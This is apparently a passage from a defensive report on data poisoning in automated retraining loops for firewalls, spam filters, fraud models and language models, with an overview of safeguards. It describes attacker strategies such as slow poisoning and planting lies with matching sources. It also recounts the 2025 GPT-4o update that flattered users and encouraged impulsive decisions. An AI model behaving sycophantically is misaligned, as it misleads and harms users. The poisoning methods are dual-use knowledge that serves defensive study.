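*WAPP* then adds a trust filter with seven parts. Two parts discard requests that the existing firewall flagged or that the website did not process successfully. Three require at least 50 network addresses, at least 50 observations, and traffic spread over at least 12 hours. The sixth limits how many requests can come from one address. The last allows a special character in a field only if it appears in at least 90% of the values seen there.

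In a test with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records, the full filter cut the share of attacks admitted from 35% to 9%. The paper's resilience score, which combines that share with the share of rules that admit at least one attack, rose from 53% to 90%. An older method by Kruegel and Vigna scored 62%.

Filtering by source contributed little. Limiting the requests per address had no effect, and requiring 50 addresses raised resilience only from 53% to 57% when used alone. An attacker with 60 addresses can meet that requirement. The 90% rule helped most. It prevents a minority of records from adding a new character to the rule, without trying to identify false records.

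The same rule made the firewall nearly unusable on the two fields. With the default settings, it blocked every test attack even when 10% of the training data were poisoned, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment. In a separate test it rejected the comment "Great product, arrived on time!" because of the comma and the exclamation mark.

In another test, lowering the threshold from 90% to 10% let through all 43 legitimate usernames, and the firewall still blocked 13 genuine attacks. But the lower threshold would be easier to poison. In the experiment with 60 addresses, the attacker got a chosen character into as many as half of the values, which is too few for the 90% rule but more than enough for a 10% rule. All these results come from controlled applications, not public websites.

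### Testing the effect of each example

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns which words are signs of spam. Their attacker sends emails that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. Users correctly mark these emails as spam, and the filter starts to count those words as evidence of spam. When such emails made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. Every label was correct, so a check for false labels would not have caught the attack.

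Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact, measures what each new email does to the filter:

1. The software draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from an initial pool.
2. It trains one filter with the new email and one without it.
3. It compares how many of the 50 test emails each filter gets wrong.
4. It repeats this with five different draws and averages the results.

If the new email makes the filter significantly worse, the software leaves it out of the training data. In a small preliminary test, this caught every dictionary attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4.

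The defence failed against a more focused attack. Suppose a company wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. It sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival's products and staff, much like the job-offer spam described earlier. Few emails in the pool contain those names, so accuracy on the pool hardly changes. In one experiment, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in a future email changed its classification 60% of the time.

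Reject on Negative Impact also depends on the initial pool. If the pool is old, training on a genuine example of a new kind of spam could lower accuracy on that pool, and the software would then reject data it needs to adapt.

### Beating the current model

The usual check before release is whether the new model makes fewer mistakes than the current one on the same labelled cases. This stops an obviously broken model. After an alarm, however, this check can be easy to pass because the current model may be doing badly.

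Suppose fraudsters change their methods and the current model's error rate rises from 5% to 15%. A replacement trained on clean recent data would have an error rate of 6%, but an attacker has added false examples to the data, so the actual replacement's error rate is 9%. It still beats the current model by six percentage points and goes into service. Nobody notices that it is worse than it should be, because nobody trained a model on clean data to compare it with.

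If the attacker set off the alarm with false labels, the comparison can be even more misleading. The current model scores badly because its predictions don't match the false labels, which the new model has just been trained to reproduce.

### Recent test data or old test data

Operators often test a model on a set-aside part of the new data, which may carry the same poison as the rest. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on one group of categories after another. The attacker altered the images in one group, for example by blurring them. The classifier did reasonably well on test images from that group, because these were blurred too, but much worse on clean ones. In one setting, poisoning one group lowered the final accuracy across all 100 categories from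 48.8% to 39.1%.

Pawlak and colleagues also built a check that doesn't rely on accuracy. It measures how far training on a new group shifts the network's internal activity, and compares this with the shift from a group assumed to be clean. The check caught 80% of the simpler attacks and 60% of attacks that altered only half of the categories in a group. It classified 92.3% of groups correctly in the first test and 86.2% in the second, but a check that never flagged anything would have been right 92% of the time, because 92% of the groups were clean. The figures imply that about half of the groups it flagged in the first test were clean, and about two thirds in the second.

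A trusted test set avoids the shared poison because its labelled examples are kept apart from live data. But it reflects conditions at the time it was collected. Suppose the bank's trusted set has 1,000 payments from last year, including 50 small late-night gift card purchases, all genuine. When the gang from the earlier example starts making such purchases, a good new model learns to flag them. If it flags 40 of the 50 in the trusted set, its error rate there rises by four percentage points, and the release check rejects it.

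Now suppose there is no gang, and an attacker disputes genuine bakery payments so that the bank labels them as fraud.

| What happened | New model on recent data | New model on the trusted set |
|---|---|---|
| Gift-card fraud really increased | better than the old model | worse than the old model |
| An attacker falsely disputed bakery payments | better than the old model | worse than the old model |

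The scores look the same in both cases, so no rule based on them alone can release the first model and reject the second. Combining the two test sets or changing the pass mark only changes which mistake is more common.

An experiment with small language models shows how hard it is to tell false claims from legitimate updates. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) had the models learn from a stream of true and false claims. One check held back any claim that the original model confidently contradicted. It held back 77% of the false claims about facts the model had already learned, but also 75% of the legitimate updates to such facts.

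Another check resembled a release test. After each round of learning, software tested the model on unrelated facts it had known before, and undid the update if its answers had got too much worse. In one setting, the model learned 40% of the new true facts with this check, compared with 67% without it, but lies still made up about 15% of the claims it accepted. The test mostly slowed learning, because a lie about one fact barely affects answers about others.

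Outside evidence worked better. When Metales and Grabenheinrich also let through held-back claims that a trusted source supported, the system learned 98% of legitimate updates, up from 24%, and no lies entered this way. That result depended on every true claim having a source and no lie having one. In a later test with sources for half of the claims, an attacker planted a matching source for 30% of the lies about known facts. The system then accepted 65 lies per 1,000 claims, compared with 41 when it relied only on a simulated fact-checker.

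For a bank, the best outside evidence is probably a fresh sample of payments that its own staff have checked. The sample can be small if software picks payments on which the old and new models disagree. An investigator who called the cardholders behind 20 of these payments would soon learn whether they had bought the gift cards themselves. An attacker who controls the accounts could still lie on the phone, so the sample should cover many unrelated customers.

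A clean and recent test set can still be unrepresentative. In *WAPP*, rules with strong supporting evidence blocked none of 108 artificial legitimate values. But when the researchers tested one of these rules on more realistic usernames, some containing separators, it blocked 28 of 43.

### How long a trial has to run

A trial release gives the new model a small share of live traffic while the old one handles the rest. This tests the new model under real conditions, which no stored test set can fully reproduce, but its mistakes affect real users. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) calls monitoring a model in use a late-stage defence, because harm may occur before anyone finds the fault.

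Small differences also take many cases to detect. If the old model has an error rate of *p₁* and the new one *p₂*, the number of labelled cases needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between two equally good models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of that size. For a rise from 5% to 6%, *n* is about 8,150. The table shows how long a trial would take at a bank that sends 500 of its 10,000 daily payments to the new model.

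| New model's error rate (old model: 5%) | Labelled cases in each group | Days of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | about 750,000 | about 1,500 |
| 5.5% | about 31,200 | 62 |
| 6% | about 8,150 | 16 |
| 7% | about 2,210 | 4 to 5 |
| 10% | about 430 | less than 1 |

The bank then has to wait for the labels, which takes another month for most payments. A short trial catches a severe decline but not a moderate one. Slow poisoning that adds a tenth of a point per round is almost impossible to detect unless the bank also compares each version with the original model, as the FDA recommends for medical devices.

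A trial with 80% power will still pass one in five of the models that are a full point worse. That may be acceptable for a single release, but an attacker who can set off the alarm repeatedly gets many attempts. If ten such models go through independent trials, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Running the new model in "shadow mode" reduces the number of cases needed. Both models score every payment, but only the old model's decisions take effect. If the new model alone is wrong on 2% of payments and the old model alone is wrong on 1%, about 2,350 labelled payments are enough to detect the difference. But investigators still check the payments the old model flagged, so some frauds that only the new model would have caught never get a correct label.

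### Harm hidden in an average

An average error rate can hide a complete failure on one uncommon type of payment. Suppose gift cards account for 50 of the bank's 10,000 daily payments, and the new model gets all of them wrong, while the old one got 5% wrong. The overall error rate rises from 5% to just under 5.5%, and a trial would need more than 34,000 labelled cases for each model to detect the change reliably. If the bank tested gift cards separately, five wrong answers in a row would raise serious doubt about the new model.

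Google's guide recommends checking that a model performs consistently across groups such as regions. This check covers only the groups on the list, and an attacker can target one that isn't, such as payments to a single shop. Testing every possible group would produce many false alarms by chance, as testing hundreds of features does.

The harm can also be limited to inputs that don't exist yet, like the rival's bid in the spam example. Similarly, if a malware writer has trained a classifier to treat a certain pattern as safe, testing won't reveal it because the test set contains no malware with that pattern. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) notes that poisoning often doesn't show up in broad measures such as accuracy.

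### Signatures that passed a test on normal traffic

Release checks fell short in research on worm signatures. In an allergy attack, an attacker tricks a signature generator into producing signatures that block legitimate traffic. Some researchers had suggested testing every new signature against a stored sample of normal traffic and discarding any that matched it. Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, argued that this test doesn't solve the problem, because normal traffic commonly has characteristics that an attacker can exploit.

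A stored sample can't contain future traffic. If a news site puts the date in its web addresses, a signature that matches next week's date will match nothing in a sample collected today, so it would pass the test and then block the site's new pages a week later.

Chung and Mok designed two attacks that a check against stored traffic could not stop, and tried them on the research systems Polygraph and Hamsa. They reported that the resulting signatures would block between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

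### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A better-documented failure involved ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

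OpenAI's staff developed this update as one of their regular improvements, not in response to an alarm, and people decided to release it. The case is therefore evidence about release checks but not about alarms.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down user ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

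The model generally scored well on stored test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test that specifically tracked sycophancy. Staff chose the favourable results over the testers' doubts and released the model.

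A larger A/B test might not have helped. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the model had just been trained on the same kind of ratings. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, both the training and the test favour a sycophantic model. This is the same problem as with the shared test set, except that no attacker is involved.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

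OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavioural problems, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgement. An automatic loop with the same numerical checks and no testers would probably have released the model too.

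## Limits on how the loop may run

A bad model can pass its release checks, so operators may also want limits on the loop itself. They can restrict how often it retrains, which data it uses and how much a new model may differ from an earlier one, and decide in advance who may stop it.

Known poisoning attacks suggest that updating models quickly helps attackers. NIST, the US standards institute, describes three cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that shares malware samples, to make the service misclassify the program. In all three cases, the attackers relied on operators continuously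 updating their models.

### Cooldowns and budgets

A cooldown sets a minimum time between retrainings. It limits the harm when noise, a broken feed or an attacker sets off one alarm after another. If each retraining costs a bank €5,000, a 30-day cooldown caps the yearly cost at about €60,000, however many alarms there are.

A cooldown between retrainings also gives an attacker fewer chances to get a bad model past the release checks. Suppose the checks miss a bad model one time in five. With weekly retraining, an attacker gets 13 attempts in three months and has about a 95% chance of getting at least one bad model through. With monthly retraining, the attacker gets three attempts and the chance falls to 49%. In Dasari's simulations, slow pipelines unintentionally acted as a cooldown.

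But an attacker can use a cooldown to delay an update that the operator needs. They set off a false alarm, wait for the retraining and then switch to a new type of fraud. The bank can't retrain again for almost a month. If the inputs that set off the false alarm also poisoned the training data, the poisoned model stays in service for all that time.

Sadeghian and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making the cooldown depend on what caused the rollback. If corrupted inputs caused it, retraining can't start until 200 cases in a row look normal or a time limit expires. If poor accuracy caused it, the system may retrain early if accuracy has fallen much further, enough labels have arrived and the inputs look clean. An attacker who can falsify labels might be able to trigger this exception too.

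These rules did no better than a single cooldown on the data stream that the researchers had chosen in advance for the comparison. On another stream, which they added after seeing earlier results, their system resumed retraining but a single cooldown did not.

A retraining budget limits how many times a model can be retrained in a period, but not when. This caps the cost, but false alarms can use up the budget before real drift begins, as they did in many of Dasari's trials. An attacker could also exhaust the budget deliberately and then change tactics.

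Reserving part of the retraining budget for a regular schedule would help. Dasari suggests combining scheduled retraining with extra retraining after alarms, but did not test this. A bank with a budget of 20 retrainings a year could retrain once a month and keep the other eight for alarms. An attacker could waste those eight, but the monthly retraining would continue.

### Making retraining harder to trigger

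If an alarm goes off when the error rate exceeds 8%, a rate that hovers between 7.9% and 8.1% could trigger a new alarm at each crossing. To prevent this, engineers use hysteresis, which means setting a lower threshold for clearing the alarm, such as 6%. The alarm then stays on while the rate hovers, and the loop treats the whole episode as one event.

The rule of 200 normal cases used by Sadeghian and colleagues similarly keeps an unreliable feed from repeatedly starting and ending the pause in retraining. But a single flagged case restarts the count, so an outsider who could get one case in every 200 flagged might block retraining until the time limit. Hysteresis also does nothing about the first false alarm.

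Requiring a second signal to confirm an alarm before retraining starts reduces false triggers. If two independent monitors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, both will give one on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. However, the system will also miss more real changes. If each monitor has an 80% chance of detecting a change within a week, the chance that both do is 64%.

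Sadeghian and colleagues' system acts on an alarm only after labels arrive and show a loss of accuracy. They tested it on five streams, each with a change inserted at a known point. Before that point, their system retrained between an eighth and a third as often as one that retrained at every ADWIN alarm. On one stream, it averaged two retrainings instead of 17. Some of the retrainings it avoided would have been useful, because the streams also contained drift besides the inserted change. When retraining required few resources, their system had a lower overall score than the other on four of the five streams.

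The detector and the accuracy measure also both use labels, so customers who falsely disputed their payments could influence both signals. A random sample of payments checked by the bank's own staff would be a more independent second signal.

Requiring two signals makes an alarm easier to suppress, because an attacker using slow poisoning has to keep only one of the monitors from firing. In the earlier experiments with combined detectors, either one could expose the attack. An operator can use both rules by letting either monitor alert staff but having software start retraining only when both fire.

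### Checking the data behind an alarm

The software quarantines the examples that caused an alarm, and staff check them before the loop may learn from them, so that setting off an alarm does not also determine the training data. The loop has to wait for this check because retraining immediately on the remaining data would usually be pointless. After real drift, the quarantined examples are the main evidence of the new conditions.

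When the batch is large, staff can check a random sample, but a small sample is likely to miss an attack that falsifies only a few of the labels. If staff call 30 cardholders and a tenth of the labels in the batch are false, the chance that the sample contains no false labels is about 4%. If only 1% are false, the chance is 74%, and staff would need to make about 300 calls to have a 95% chance of finding one.

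Sadeghian and colleagues partially tested quarantine. Their software looked for missing, frozen or unusual input values and kept suspicious cases out of the drift detector's statistics, although the model still had to score them. It caught 99.9% of corrupted cases when the corruption was blatant, without flagging any clean ones, but only 0.5% when the researchers designed the corruption to evade it.

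A pipeline can also hold data back before training when no alarm has gone off. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, describes frontrunning, an attack that exploits a known timetable. An attacker could exploit scheduled retraining in much the same way. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times twice a month, and an analysis the agencies cite found that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia with edits made just beforehand. The agencies recommend copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

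A retraining loop could hold each record for two weeks before adding it to the training set. This would give customers and staff time to correct false labels, but it would also delay the model's response to real changes by two weeks. It would not help against false data that looked valid to reviewers, as the NSA acknowledges.

### Recording where data came from

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a cryptographically signed database that accepts additions but no undetected changes. Anyone who revises the data signs the revision. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the software aborts the training and the operator audits the database.

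These measures protect data after the bank has stored them, but they don't show that the data were true when they arrived. For example, a customer can submit a false dispute through the bank's normal form, and the record will be valid even though the claim is false.

Provenance is more useful once someone suspects a problem. In the earlier example of amounts sent in cents, staff could use it to see that all the affected payments came through one processor. After an attack, they could look for other records from the same accounts. The main burdens are storage and engineering work, and operators still need a way to remove old data from a database designed to preserve everything.

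### A reference window that retraining can't replace

A monitor that resets its baseline after every retraining can miss gradual damage, because the damage becomes part of the baseline. One remedy is to keep two reference windows. The first moves with the data and detects sudden changes. The second holds data that staff have checked and that the retraining program cannot overwrite. The operator can then see recent changes as well as how far the data have drifted from the checked set.

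A fixed window keeps triggering alarms after a lasting, legitimate change, so someone has to decide when to replace it. An attacker may try to get false data into the replacement.

Sadeghian and colleagues compromise by starting the baseline for their input-quality checks with clean data and letting only cases that pass the checks update it. They say this prevents the baseline from drifting towards the corruption it is supposed to detect. That claim is too strong, because 99.5% of the subtly corrupted cases passed the checks and could have changed the baseline. A patient attacker exploits the same weakness by sending points just inside a detector's limit.

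### Caps on total change

An operator can also limit how many decisions a new model may change. Let *d*(A, B) be the share of a stored set of inputs on which models A and B give different answers. If the original model M₀ and a later model Mₙ disagree about an input, at least one release in between must have changed the answer. Therefore

*d*(M₀, Mₙ) ≤ *d*(M₀, M₁) + *d*(M₁, M₂) + … + *d*(Mₙ₋₁, Mₙ).

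Capping disagreement with the previous model at 1% limits each term on the right but not their sum. After 30 releases, the latest model may disagree with the original on up to 30% of inputs. The disagreement reaches 30% if every release changes a different 1% of the answers and none changes back. If each release instead reversed a random 1% of yes-or-no answers, some changes would cancel out and the expected total would be about 23%. A patient attacker would try to avoid such cancellation.

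Capping each release's disagreement with a fixed earlier model, M₀, limits the total change over any number of releases. If the cap is 5% of the stored inputs, the error rate on those inputs can't rise more than five percentage points above M₀'s, because two models that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so the cap works even if labels arrive a month late.

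The fixed cap also blocks large legitimate changes. If fraudsters change their methods so much that a good model has to change 8% of its answers, the bank can't release it until someone approves a new reference model. Each such renewal restarts the allowance, so with a 5% cap, four renewals allow a total change of up to 25%. Whoever approves a renewal should also compare the new model with the first one, much as the FDA recommends for medical devices.

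An overall cap on changed decisions, like an average error rate, can hide a large change in one type of payment. Gift cards made up 0.5% of payments in the earlier example, so a new model could reverse every gift card decision and use only a tenth of a 5% cap. Separate caps for important types of payment would help.

Some training methods limit the influence of individual records. NIST lists defences that divide the training data into separate groups and train a model on each. Suppose 50 such models vote on a payment, and 40 call it fraudulent. If a false record can affect only one group, an attacker needs at least 15 false records to produce a tie. This minimum can be proved mathematically, but an attacker with thousands of accounts could exceed it. Each model also learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which may make it less accurate.

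### Why restoring the model is not enough

Suppose the bank's model has learned from false disputes to block bakery payments. Staff notice and restore the previous model, but the false labels stay in the log. The restored model correctly approves bakery payments, but the monitor counts those approvals as errors, and another alarm goes off. The loop then trains on the same log and produces much the same bad model.

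If the loop trains only on the last 30 days of data, the false labels disappear after a month unless the attacker sends more. Keeping all the data can reduce harmful feedback, but the false labels then remain until someone removes them.

A full rollback restores three things:

- the earlier model;
- a clean version of the training data, or the current data without the suspect records;
- the monitor's statistics and reference window from a time before the fault.

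Resetting the monitor alone may not work. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that if corrupted data is still arriving, a reset detector learns from it immediately and the false alarms continue. They therefore filter the inputs before passing them to the detector.

Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends keeping versions of both data and models. Staff would still have to work out which version is clean. If the poisoning was slow, there may be no clear date when it began, and restoring a version from six months ago would discard six months of useful learning. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on the deployed model back to the training examples responsible. Staff could then remove those examples and keep the rest.

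Experiments give limited support to automatic rollback. In 22 of 30 runs on the stream with subtle corruption, the system built by Sadeghian and colleagues rolled back a model for poor accuracy after the corruption began. Its average score was still lower than that of a system that simply retrained at every alarm. The difference was equivalent to about 25,800 correct predictions on a stream of about 539,000 cases, or almost 5%.

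This is probably partly because the cautious system trained its replacements on fewer labelled examples. In a separate test, the researchers removed staged release, and therefore rollback, from the same system. Its score rose on 11 of 13 streams when the penalty for a retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction. These streams contained faults and natural drift but no attackers, and the scoring treated all wrong predictions as equally harmful. An operator who fears a single disastrous release may still accept a lower average score to keep staged release and rollback.

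### When to stop the loop

If retraining has fixed a problem, the alarms should stop. Repeated alarms suggest a different cause, such as a broken feed, poisoned data or a badly set threshold. A stopping rule therefore prevents the loop from making more changes after, for example, three alarms in two weeks, until a person has investigated.

Suppose real changes that require retraining occur independently, about once every 90 days. The chance of three or more in a given two-week period is then about 1 in 1,800. Three alarms in two weeks are therefore a good reason to ask someone to look, though they don't prove that something is broken, because one gradual change can set off several alarms.

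The rule gives attackers another way to block updates, because they can freeze the model by triggering three false alarms. The operator therefore needs someone available to investigate, and a way to release an approved update while the automatic loop is off. In a fast-moving attack such as a computer worm, even a short freeze could be harmful.

Kloft and Laskov showed that pausing updates when their detector rejects too many legitimate points can provide a mathematical guarantee. But using this rule requires a reliable way to tell which points are legitimate, and a bank rarely has one for live payments.

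### Who may trigger, train and release

In a typical automated loop, software can access everything with one set of credentials. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman et al., 2021) divides such a system into 15 components, based on platforms at Uber and Google. It also distinguishes between attackers who can change only the raw data, those who can reach the labels or the validation data, and those with access to the whole pipeline, who can reach every component.

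Giving the monitor, the training program and the release program separate permissions makes it harder for an intruder with one kind of access to gain another. The monitor may request retraining but can't start it. The training program may read approved data and store a candidate model, but it can't change the release tests or redirect traffic. The release program may put a tested candidate into service, but it can't edit the training data or create a model. An intruder who takes over the monitor can then send false retraining requests but can't install a model directly.

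These can be three software accounts, so even a small team can use them. The operator can also reserve the release permission for a person. Separate accounts take more work to set up and slow down emergency repairs, because nobody can fix every part of the system from one account.

Separate permissions do little against a customer who submits false disputes, because the false labels pass through the system by the normal route and each program does only what its permissions allow. They mainly protect against stolen credentials, dishonest employees and software faults.

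*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for adding security to machine-learning operations, defines eight roles, from business stakeholder to security engineer. The roles divide work by expertise more than by authority. Data scientists train and validate the models, but the MLOps engineer manages the automated pipelines, deploys and monitors the models, and updates the system. An organisation that adopted these roles would still have to decide whether the same person may both start a retraining and release the resulting model.

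### What official and industry guidance recommends

The guidance is most consistent on data. NIST recommends access controls, cleaning and validation of training data, and records that prove where a dataset came from and that nobody has altered it. NSA advises operators to clean the data before every training run and to validate the system whenever new data or user feedback enters it. AWS recommends logging who changed the training data, what they changed and when. None of these recommendations comes with a test of a complete retraining loop under attack.

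NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and notes that cleaning the data works less well against stealthy attackers than against those who control a large share of the data.

The guidance is less consistent about what an alarm means. NSA says that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This may be a reasonable first guess, but an attacker who knew the rule would make changes gradually. The agencies' examples of drift also include a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, which is abrupt but not an attack. They recommend regular retraining for drift, but after a change of units the operator should correct the data first.

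AWS treats unexpected drift as a possible early sign of tampering. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers may shift the data slowly and deliberately. In their framework, drift starts a "secure" retraining, which checks the new data for poisoning and keeps earlier versions for rollback. They also recommend several detection methods and protected baselines. Their framework comes closest to a policy for alarm-triggered retraining, but an operator would still have to choose the thresholds and decide what counts as passing the poisoning check.

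None of the eight steps in the AWS guidance limits how often a model may retrain or how much it may change over many releases. An operator could follow all eight and still retrain every hour. The guidance does recommend comparing each new model with previous versions on a consistent test set, which could reveal cumulative change if the operator keeps an old enough version.

| Safeguard | Failure it limits | Main weakness | Support |
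|---|---|---|---|
| Cooldown | Repeated retraining in a short time | Delays needed updates | Sadeghian and colleagues tested versions that depend on the cause, with mixed results |
| Retraining budget | Unlimited cost | False alarms can exhaust it | Dasari tested budgets and found this weakness |
| Separate thresholds for raising and clearing | One problem causing many alarms | An alarm may stay on too long | Sadeghian and colleagues included a similar rule in their system |
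| Confirmation by a second signal | Retraining after a false alarm | Misses more real changes | Sadeghian and colleagues found fewer early retrainings but usually lower scores |
| Holding back alarm data | Learning from an attacker's examples | Takes time and staff | Sadeghian and colleagues tested a filter for the detector's data |
| Provenance records | Tampering with stored data, slow clean-up | False data can have a valid record | NIST, NSA and AWS recommend them |
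| Protected reference window | Gradual damage becoming the new normal | Keeps raising alarms after lasting changes | Zhang and colleagues recommend secure baselines |
| Cap against a fixed model | Many small changes adding up | Blocks large legitimate changes | The limit follows from arithmetic |
| Rollback of model, data and monitor | A bad model returning after its removal | Can discard useful learning | AWS recommends versions of data and models |
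| Stopping rule | Retraining again and again on a fault | An attacker can freeze the model | Kloft and Laskov analysed a related rule |
| Separate permissions | One stolen account controlling the whole loop | Doesn't stop false data from customers | NIST recommends access controls for training data |
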